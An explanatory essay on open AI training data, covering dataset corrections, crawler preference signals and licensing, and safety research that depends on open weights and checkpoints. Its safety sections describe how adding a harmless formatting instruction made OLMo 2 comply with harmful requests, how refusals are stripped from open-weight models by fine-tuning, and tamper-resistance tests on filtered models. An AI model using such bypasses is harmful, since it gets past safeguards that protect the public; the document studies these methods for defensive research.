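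Mozilla and EleutherAI brought dataset builders together in 2024 to agree on better practices, and the Common Pile's creators presented an early draft there. The resulting paper, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), recommends making datasets reproducible, reducing harm, respecting website owners' preference signals and preserving data for the long term. These aims can conflict, because removing someone's medical records at their request changes a dataset that researchers need unchanged to repeat an experiment.

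### How far a correction reaches

Advocates of open data often argue that publishing a dataset makes its faults correctable. The case of LAION-5B suggests that publishing at least helps people find them. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the study only because the dataset was open, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. The licensing mistake in The Stack was also found after publication.

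Problems in open datasets are not always corrected, because somebody has to act on a complaint. The first concerns raised about child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B had no effect until David Thiel investigated them at a well-equipped Stanford laboratory. By then, any user had been able to reach the images for more than a year. Ordinary volunteers could not have done Thiel's work, since searching for such images is a crime in many countries.

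Old copies of a dataset remain after its publisher corrects it. People had downloaded BigCode's dataset The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. BigCode's terms require users to update their copies, but BigCode has no practical way to check whether they do. LAION can only urge users to clean or replace their copies.

Removing data from a dataset has even less effect on models already trained on it. Removing specific information from a trained model's weights is "an open technical challenge", according to Hughes and colleagues, so BigCode masked private details before training. Developers can retrain a model without the offending data, but this costs about as much as the original training. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless their makers had added safety measures. When Hendrix interviewed him in late December 2023, he knew of no platform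 that had removed any of these models, of which there were probably thousands. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users had already uploaded their own copies.

Developers can make later removals easier by publishing scripts for rebuilding a dataset instead of the data itself, as the Apertus team does. Anyone who runs the scripts gets only what the original sources still offer, so many earlier deletions carry over. But two teams that run them a year apart may end up with different datasets. For the original 2025 model, the Apertus developers also went back through older web archives and removed pages whose owners had since blocked AI crawlers.

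### Legal risk for those who publish

A common argument against publishing datasets is that it exposes the publisher to lawsuits that secretive developers escape. Baack, Biderman and colleagues report that developers often cite the threat of litigation as a reason for disclosing less about their data. Publication does make a legal claim easier to prepare. Writers who sued Meta in July 2023 cited the company's paper on the first Llama model, which named a collection of pirated books among the training sources. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published later that month, described the training data only in general terms.

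Companies that keep their training data secret still get sued. Anthropic never published its training data, yet in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books. LAION, by contrast, won the best-known case against it. A Hamburg court dismissed a photographer's copyright claim in 2024 because German law allows copying for scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

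These cases suggest that publishers of open data are easier to sue, but that plaintiffs stand to gain more from suing wealthy companies. Secrecy probably protects better against complaints from individuals, who may never discover that a closed dataset contains their photograph or medical file. Even a weak claim can seriously burden a non-profit with little money for lawyers.

### The EU's required summary of training data

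The EU's AI Act reduces the advantage of secrecy by requiring every developer, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum the summary must contain. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the websites from which they collected the most text, which for most companies means the top 10% of sites by volume. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that they can disclose less about data they licensed privately. They must publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model.

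The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. It graded them using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

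AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, has since recorded 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance, which could lead to fines. AIAL's grades reflect its own reading of the law, and regulators may accept less detail. But the owner of a small website would learn very little even from a complete summary, because their site would probably fall outside the top 10%. By contrast, programmers can check whether BigCode used their code by typing in a username.

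## Consent and reciprocity in the use of public data

The Stack's opt-out tool and the EU's training summaries mostly help people after a developer has collected their work. Website owners can also state their wishes beforehand in a file for crawlers, the programs that automatically visit web pages and save copies. That file was designed for a different purpose, and attempts to replace it have exposed deep disagreements about what people who publish online can fairly ask for.

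### Reachable, licensed and accepted

Data is reachable if a crawler can download it without a password or payment. Most news articles, blog photographs and forum posts are reachable, but this doesn't give anyone permission to republish them.

Data is licensed for reuse if its rights holders have given permission in advance. Wikipedia's editors give this permission through a licence from Creative Commons, a US non-profit that writes standard terms for sharing work. Anyone may copy an article if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms.

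Whether people accept AI training on their work is a separate question from whether they gave it an open licence. Someone who wrote a Wikipedia article about beetles in 2009 agreed to let others copy it, but was almost certainly not thinking of chatbots. But a photographer who never chose a licence may be happy for a cancer researcher to train a model on her pictures.

The law doesn't follow any of these distinctions exactly. EU copyright law lets anyone analyse text and data they can lawfully access, including for AI training, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Scientific research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of. A preference signal can therefore have legal force in the EU, while in the United States much depends on how courts apply fair use.

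### How robots.txt works

A website's robots.txt is a short text file at a fixed address. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading small servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022.

A robots.txt file consists of groups of rules, each naming one or more crawlers and listing the parts of the site they may or may not fetch. If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies. A group addressed to an asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere. The file can't block a crawler, so the system depends on crawler operators choosing to comply.

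Robots.txt works reasonably well for keeping crawlers out of a calendar with endless pages, but it is a poor way to express consent. Its rules name crawlers instead of purposes, so an owner who objects to AI training has to know the name of every developer's crawler. The rules also cover only the fetching of a page, not its later use. Linguists, search start-ups and AI companies all use the public archive that Common Crawl's crawler builds, so an owner who blocks that crawler to keep a page out of AI training also withholds it from the linguists and search start-ups.

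Whoever runs the server also controls its robots.txt file. A novelist whose story appears in an online magazine can't edit the magazine's file, and the magazine's preferences may differ from hers.

### The audit of 14,000 domains

For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains. These domains supply the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined nearly 4,000 of the largest sources with 10,000 domains drawn at random.

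In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules fully restricted at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The figures differ because C4 contains many small, neglected sites whose owners never changed their settings, while news organisations and large forums reacted quickly. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

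These percentages describe what websites asked for, and the audit didn't test whether crawlers obeyed.

The audit found many contradictions between websites' robots.txt files and their terms of service. Terms can distinguish between research and commercial use, or forbid using the content to build a competing product, but robots.txt can't express these conditions. A developer who follows one may therefore breach the other, and a crawler can't reliably interpret legal prose.

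Site owners also blocked crawlers unevenly. Of the sites that blocked any of the AI organisations studied, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and 83.4% blocked Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, but many didn't block Google, Meta or Cohere. Some robots.txt files named crawlers that the companies concerned didn't recognise. *Consent in Crisis* attributes many of the omissions to owners who didn't know about smaller developers or couldn't keep their lists current.

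*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, tested how respecting such refusals affects a model's performance. It compared models of 1.5 billion weights trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. General knowledge hardly suffered, but models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the data excluded major publishers. The models were small, so the result may not hold for leading systems, but it weakens the claim that respecting refusals makes it impossible to train a useful model.

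### The IETF's attempt at a better signal

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 and asked it to deliver two standards by August. One would define a vocabulary for the uses that a publisher can allow or refuse, and the other would specify how to attach those preferences to web pages. Anyone may join the discussion, and participants include publishers, search and AI companies, browser makers, librarians and digital rights advocates. Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group. Martin Thomson of Mozilla edits both standards, the first with Paul Keller of Open Future and the second with Gary Illyes of Google.

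The group seemed close to finishing in mid-2025, but its final call for objections in September failed. Some participants argued that AI is a technique and not a purpose. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the IETF's own account, compares refusing AI as such to refusing to let programmers process a page with Python. Search engines, translation tools and screen readers all use AI, and most publishers don't want to exclude them. The chairs moved the deadline to August 2026, and the editors began defining preferences by what people do with the content.

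The latest version, which Keller and Thomson (2026) published in September as *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories:

| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | train-ai | Changing the weights of a model that generates content |
| AI Use | ai-use | Giving such a model a page that the user didn't supply directly |
| Search | search | Choosing pages and directing people to them, with links and excerpts but no generated summaries |

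For each category of use, a publisher can allow the use, refuse it or state no preference, which software treats as unknown. If a crawler receives conflicting statements about a page, a refusal outweighs a permission. The editors warn that none of the text yet reflects consensus.

Search has been one of the hardest points. Practically all search engines now rely on AI, as the chairs acknowledged in March 2026, so publishers fear that refusing AI training will remove them from search results. Under the September draft, a publisher that allows search also allows any internal processing it needs, including training a model used only for the search engine. The publisher could then refuse general training and still appear in search results.

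Publishers also want a say when a chatbot looks up their pages to write an answer. At a meeting in Toronto, they cited evidence that this crawling was displacing visits from search engines, and complained about recipes that chatbots had combined from several sources, according to the *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*. Another participant replied that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Keller and Thomson's August draft had no category for this use, but they added one, AI Use, a month later. Participants still disagree about whether a user who pastes in a link has supplied the page "directly".

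The definition of training has also moved back and forth. In Toronto, most people in the room preferred a definition covering AI models in general, partly because a company could train a model for classification and later use it to generate text. The September draft covers only generative models and excludes models that developers use solely for other tasks, even if those models could generate content.

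European rights holders had wanted a broader category that matched the EU's legal term, text and data mining, so that one signal would clearly reserve their rights. Keller warned about how leaving it out would affect them, according to minutes from June 2025. The September draft has no such category.

Libraries and universities tend to avoid legal risk, so some participants wanted a list of legitimate reasons for disregarding a preference, such as research, archiving and accessibility. Opponents argued that a technical standards body has no mandate to write exceptions to what amounts to a licence. Keller and Thomson keep the standard neutral by leaving the question out of it, but this gives cautious librarians little reassurance.

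One unresolved clause would greatly affect open-weight developers by requiring anyone who distributes a trained model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, or to state which uses are consistent with them. A developer that trained on billions of pages would need careful records to do this. People who download the weights could still ignore the information, just as they ignore use restrictions in licences.

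The August 2026 deadline passed without a finished standard. In early November, Nottingham was polling members about a further meeting in February 2027.

### A narrower promise from four companies

Large AI companies then moved ahead with the part they could agree on. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to honour a shared opt-out from training, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had drafted. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* borrows the working group's definition of training but needs no new commands. A website adds an ordinary robots.txt group that names a purpose, "__usage_ai-training", where a crawler's name would normally go. The proposal is an individual draft and has no official standing at the IETF.

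Under this scheme, even an existing file that disallows every crawler doesn't express a training preference until the site adds the new group, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. If a site uses the opt-out without mentioning Google's existing control, Google will also stop using the site's pages to inform answers in its Gemini apps, whereas Microsoft will offer a separate preference for that.

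Microsoft promised to support the signal from 1 February 2027, Google from early 2027 and OpenAI within months. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* reports that Anthropic already supports it, but Search Engine Journal says Kelley announced only that development had started. Meta had not committed by 8 November, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*.

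The promise solves the problem of listing every crawler, at least for these four companies. It doesn't cover pages they have already collected, and it lets each company decide the more contested question of AI-written answers.

### One library's preference, step by step

Suppose a library puts local letters and oral histories online. It wants people to find them through search engines but doesn't want generative models trained on them, except for a folder of very old books. Using the method that Illyes and Thomson (2026) set out in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, the library writes:

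```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /old-books/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

A compliant crawler reads this file first. The file allows it to fetch everything, so it downloads a 1912 letter and records the preference alongside it. Its operator can list the letter in a search engine but leaves it out of the training data for a chatbot. The library hasn't mentioned AI Use and the draft standard sets no default, so whether the chatbot may look up the letter to answer a question is unknown. If the crawler copied the letter before the library added these lines, the new preference would apply only after the crawler had read the new file and fetched the letter again.

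Next, a web archive saves the letter and republishes it on its own site. A second crawler that finds this copy reads the archive's robots.txt, not the library's. If the archive's robots.txt contains no preferences, the crawler can take the letter for training without ignoring any instruction it has read. The archive could prevent this by sending the library's preference with each copy, but it would have to adapt its software. Illyes and Thomson mention two alternatives. A preference embedded in the letter's file would travel with it, though plain text has no standard place to put one. A public registry could link preferences to particular works, but crawlers would have to consult it.

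A crawler that ignores the library's robots.txt file can download everything. The library could block the crawler's network address or require a login, but this would inconvenience ordinary readers somewhat, and the crawler's operator could switch to other addresses. The library's refusal might help in an EU court if it holds the copyright in the letters, but for many letters it doesn't, because copyright normally belongs to the writer's heirs. Non-compliance is common enough to matter. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a study by Duke University researchers, found that crawlers complied less often as the rules became stricter, and that some kinds rarely checked the file at all.

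### Asking for something in return

A yes-or-no signal can't express "yes, if you give something back". In June 2025, Creative Commons began developing a set of such conditions, called CC signals. Its first proposal let the steward of a collection ask AI developers to give credit, and also to contribute to the people who maintain the collection, contribute to the wider commons (resources that many people maintain and share), or make the resulting AI system open. Creative Commons (2025) describes the aims as reciprocity, recognition and sustainability.

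In its April 2026 *Update on CC Signals*, Creative Commons defended its slow pace, saying that its work affects the infrastructure of the commons and needs consultation. It met open knowledge organisations in Chicago in November to refine the first legal tool. An alpha version is planned for early 2027, so nobody can yet test whether developers will honour the signals.

Publishers who want money have moved faster. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website link its robots.txt to a licence that software can read. The licence can allow free use, require attribution, or set a price for each page crawled or each AI answer that uses the content. Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for news feeds, and former Ask.com chief executive Doug Leeds launched RSL in September 2025 with support from publishers including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium. Version 1.0, released that December, includes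 an option developed with Creative Commons to ask for a contribution instead of a fixed price.

RSL's founders also set up a collective to negotiate on behalf of publishers, much as music societies do for songwriters. The format can't make anyone pay, but network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which backed the standard, can block crawlers on a publisher's behalf. No large AI developer had publicly agreed to pay through RSL when version 1.0 appeared.

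### Three positions and three tests

People who favour openness by default argue that restrictions first affect those who obey them. A company that copied the web in 2020 keeps its copy and can afford to license more, while a new archive or university group has to work with what remains. The non-profit Common Crawl has crawled the web since 2007, gives its archive away and follows robots.txt, so the blocks found in the audit directly reduce what researchers without their own crawler can study.

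Publishers have had difficulty withdrawing material from Common Crawl's archive. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive contained articles from subscription news sites, and that articles remained after publishers had asked for their removal. Common Crawl denied misleading publishers and said its crawler doesn't go behind paywalls. Even prompt removal would leave other people's copies in place, as happened with LAION-5B.

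Those who put consent first would collect data only from people who have agreed. Mozilla's Common Voice, launched in 2017, comes close. Volunteers read sentences aloud or check other people's recordings, knowing that developers will use them to train speech software. By mid-2025 they had contributed more than 30,000 hours in over 130 languages. OpenAI trained the first version of its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, over 20 times as much. Asking for consent therefore yields much less data, but for a language with hardly any recordings online, asking its speakers may be the only way to get any. The Common Pile meets a weaker standard of consent because it relies on existing open licences.

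Common Voice also shows that consent doesn't guarantee reciprocity. Contributors agree to put their recordings in the public domain, so they have no right to anything in return, even if a company uses the recordings to build a profitable product. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in its own campaign and refused to release them on such terms because it wanted Māori speakers to control and benefit from the results.

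Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, is a better test of conditional openness, because its content is already free to reuse and the dispute is mainly about cost. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to serve images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. They accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which the foundation stores on servers near them, while crawlers also fetch millions of obscure pages from its main data centres. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

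Refusing AI training would be hard to reconcile with Wikipedia's licence, so the Wikimedia Foundation asks heavy users to pay for a service instead. The service, Wikimedia Enterprise, delivers the same free content in a convenient format with guaranteed reliability. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. The arrangement works with large companies because they need fresh, well-structured data and have reputations to protect, but neither reason to pay applies to a small, anonymous scraper.

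Information Today's *CC Signals and Pay to Crawl* quotes Creative Commons' general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, describing a "crisis in the commons" as information disappears from the web or moves behind barriers. Such barriers are the main danger of charging for access, because a fee aimed at AI companies can also keep out a student or an archivist. Wikimedia avoids this problem by keeping its free version open to everyone, though it still must limit programs that overload its servers.

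Mozilla is trying to let each community set the terms for sharing its data. Since October 2025 it has distributed Common Voice only through its Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where the groups that supply a dataset can choose its licence, decide who may download it and ask for payment. Common Voice is still free, but developers now have to create an account and accept terms, including a promise not to identify the speakers, which Mozilla relies on them to keep.

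## Safety research that depends on open models and data

Outsiders can do a great deal of safety research without published models or data, since anyone with a paid account can test a closed model for bias, false answers or whether it will help with a crime. Advocates of openness often argue that publishing models and data makes AI safer because outsiders can study them. The narrower claim that needs testing is that some safety research requires a model's weights, its training data, or its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A paid interface provides none of these.

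A company can also let vetted outsiders study a closed model in more depth, for example by running their experiments on the company's computers, which researchers call structured access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access. With "black-box" access, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs. "White-box" access adds the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, internal documents and the ability to fine-tune the model. A study is good evidence for openness only if researchers could not realistically have done it through structured access.

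### Tracing a fault to the training data

Ai2's fully open OLMo releases include checkpoints, so outsiders can repeat one stage of training with different data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used this to explain a fault in OLMo 2. Late in the model's training, Ai2 had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers to favour the better answer in each pair. Software had produced these pairs by collecting answers from 20 language models and having OpenAI's GPT-4o grade them. It used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

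Xiao and Aranguri found that the finished model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They generated 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts. The 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, while the checkpoint from before preference training almost never did. Standard safety tests tend to miss this fault because they present harmful requests without such additions.

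To find the cause, the researchers compared activations. For a prompt p, let r₀ be the earlier checkpoint's refusal and r₁ the finished model's harmful answer. They fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint, averaged its activations over each one, and subtracted:

v = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

The result, v, is a list of numbers that represents the change in behaviour as a direction. They averaged v over 150 prompts. They then calculated a similar direction, d, for every training pair by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. The score for each pair was the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

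score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means the pair pushed the model towards the harmful behaviour, a score near 0 means the pair had little to do with that behaviour, and a negative score means the pair pushed the model away from it. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the request was harmful and the grading process had ranked an answer that complied above one that refused.

A high score does not prove that a pair caused the fault, so Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference training on changed data. When they removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.67%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.66%, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to about 68%. Swapping random pairs also reduced harmful answers, to 4.96%,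 so the choice of pairs explains only part of the drop to 1.66%.

The researchers' scoring method mattered less than their access to the data. They also had a language model score each answer for toxicity, and removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs brought the rate down to 3.61%. With only 3,000 pairs removed, the toxicity scores worked better than the activation method. Both methods needed the training pairs, and the retraining also needed the earlier checkpoint.

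Someone using the model through a paid interface could have found the fault by adding formatting instructions to harmful requests, but could not have traced it to particular training pairs. A closed developer could have made the study possible by giving the researchers its preference data, an earlier checkpoint and enough computing power to retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri write that no other recent, competitive model comes with these materials, so they could test their method on only one family of models and one harmful behaviour.

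Open data also allows a quicker kind of tracing. Ai2's OLMoTrace searches OLMo's training data for phrases that match the model's output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to examine OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found that 96.4% of the matching documents for English answers came from the first and largest stage of training. These matches are weaker evidence than retraining would provide, because a matching phrase doesn't show that a document shaped the model's judgement, and most matches would probably come from the largest body of text anyway.

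### Following a model's internal development

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by examining its internal computations. In 2023, EleutherAI released *Pythia*, a family of models for this work that range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order and published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can compare models of different sizes at the same stage of training.

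*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo to measure how widely a model's activations spread across different directions, which gives an idea of how many distinct features the model uses to represent text. The activations first collapsed into a few directions, then spread out as the models memorised short sequences of words, and later became more compressed as performance on many tasks improved. The same three phases appeared in layers throughout the network.

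*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also reports expansion followed by compression in OLMo 2, but finds much less compression in some smaller models. This may be partly because the smaller models' public checkpoints begin relatively late in training. Neither study identifies a dangerous behaviour, but both are indirectly relevant to safety because developers who know when an ability forms may be better able to prevent or change it.

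Few developers publish the checkpoints that such research requires. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) needed frequent checkpoints from reasonably large models. All nine models it used came from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects.

Structured access could have worked well here. A company could run the researchers' code on its own checkpoints and send back the measurements without revealing any weights. Companies also do interpretability research themselves, as Anthropic does on its Claude models. But in those cases, the company decides which questions to study, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments to check the results.

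### Auditing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

One of the main audits of 2026 did not need open weights, though auditing a released model might seem the clearest case for them. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights.

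In one test, models had to develop attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

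UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to give the model the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once its weights were available. The weights would let the institute run the model on its own machines and return to the same version later.

However, the comparison with closed US models shows that structured access is enough for many tests of a model's abilities if the company cooperates. The evaluators tested those models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. Ordinary customers can't do this. An audit of an open-weight model also has to consider what people could make it do after altering it. Testers can examine this only if they have the weights or permission to fine-tune the model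 without the usual restrictions.

### How far structured access could replace publication

The OLMo, Pythia and Kimi studies suggest that structured access could in principle replace publication for much of this research. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or access to a model's internals, and that what they do receive depends on the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, which set what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have. These levels would help evaluators and companies agree on what access a test requires, but they wouldn't give university researchers a right to that access.

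The 25 companies whose letter Huang shared also argued that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite was at least as likely. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, as do many of the signatories. The OLMo study shows that open materials can help people find and correct a fault. But it needed a small model with unusually complete data, so it supports releasing research models in full more than it supports releasing only the weights of the most powerful models.

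### Why ordinary safeguards do not last

Publishing weights also creates the problem of building safeguards that still work once other people have the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in five areas: choosing training data, training models to resist alteration, testing altered models, releasing models in stages, and tracking where they go afterwards.

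Companies that run closed models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, use separate software to block harmful prompts and answers, and watch for customers who break the rules. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the separate software, and they escape the monitoring.

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little money or skill. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a 2025 opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, noted that thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed were available on Hugging Face. These included hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested for misuse before release. Ordinary customisation can also weaken safeguards by accident.

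Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers compare safeguards by how much further training they withstand. According to the survey, most earlier methods tried to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model had learned it, and the knowledge proved hard to remove completely.

### Deep Ignorance

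EleutherAI and UK AISI tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the architecture of one of the Pythia models. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

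The researchers couldn't read hundreds of millions of documents, so they filtered in two stages. A quick search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and stayed in the data. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were actually about the hazardous topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

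The researchers tested two versions of the filter. The stricter one skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The other version applied the second stage to this final set and removed about half as much from it. Both versions deliberately removed too much, because the researchers were more concerned about missing hazardous text than about losing harmless biology text.

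For comparison, the researchers took the model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations when it processes hazardous material and is meant to leave them unchanged otherwise. The researchers also combined circuit breaking with a related method, and applied both to the filtered models.

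The main test was a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts consider related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. Such tests can be misleading, since always choosing the longest answer would get 46% of the original questions right. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also created a harder version that did not show the model all the options together. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

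The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times as much as the comparison methods withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in filtered models either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking.

| Safeguard | Further training on threat-related text | Relevant passage in the prompt | Both together |
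|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed much sooner | Resisted | Failed |
| Filtered data and circuit breaking | Resisted at least about as well as filtering alone | Resisted | Failed |

The passage test used 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models could answer well when the prompt included the relevant summary, so they could use facts they had not learned in training. This is a serious weakness if someone connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find the material directly, so the model might add little. Their argument is more convincing for finding a fact than for understanding a difficult paper.

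Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general ability, as measured by tests of common sense, reading comprehension and a wide range of academic subjects other than biology. But the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had learned enough biology for the experiment, so none of the models was competitive with others of its size. The models had also not been trained as chatbots. A filter that removes nearly a tenth of the training documents might do more harm to a strong commercial model.

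The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle. Their longest test took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and anyone able to carry out a short training run could probably afford a longer one. They think obtaining suitable text would be harder. The test questions and accompanying collection reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. But nobody knows how much hazardous text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

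The researchers also tried to strengthen the safeguard by teaching models false information about biological threats. This did not work, and often improved the models' scores on the test. Training on text that sounded like biology may have helped them guess the answers.

### Later evidence on filtering

Filtering seems to work better on specialised knowledge than on behaviour. Casper and colleagues review studies in which removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably prevent models from producing it, probably because a model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts. Filtering also failed in one test involving gpt-oss, so details of the method may matter a great deal. Filtering is especially difficult in cybersecurity because attacking and defending a computer require much of the same knowledge. The survey by Casper and colleagues has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*,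 so its favourable view of filtering in biology does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

A filter that removes whole documents can discard a useful textbook because of one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford excluded individual tokens instead. They found that token filtering removed unwanted knowledge with less damage to other abilities, and that it was more effective in larger models.

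Other researchers doubt how reliable the reported resistance is. *DETER* (2026), a November paper on suppressing knowledge during training, notes that earlier safeguards have proved substantially less durable than claimed under stronger attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examined the *Deep Ignorance* models. It rewrote their weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left their outputs unchanged, and found that an unfiltered model could then recover more slowly than a filtered one under one kind of further training. Missing information may therefore explain only part of the original result. The finding applies to a particular kind and amount of training, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless, but a successful filter doesn't prove that a model will resist alteration.

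### Removable modules

Filtering also makes it hard for developers to give the knowledge to only some users. A vaccine laboratory may need a model that understands virology in detail, while the public version should lack that understanding. Anthropic describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" because each version would need its own training run, which is extremely expensive for a leading model.

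The software company AE Studio worked with Anthropic on an alternative called GRAM, short for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small group of extra weights to each layer of a model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both its general weights and its virology weights, but training sometimes updates only the virology weights. Most of what the model learns about virology should therefore end up in those weights, which the developer can later delete.

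The general weights must also work when a module is missing. During training on ordinary text, the researchers occasionally switched on a random module so that the model would perform well on general subjects with or without it.

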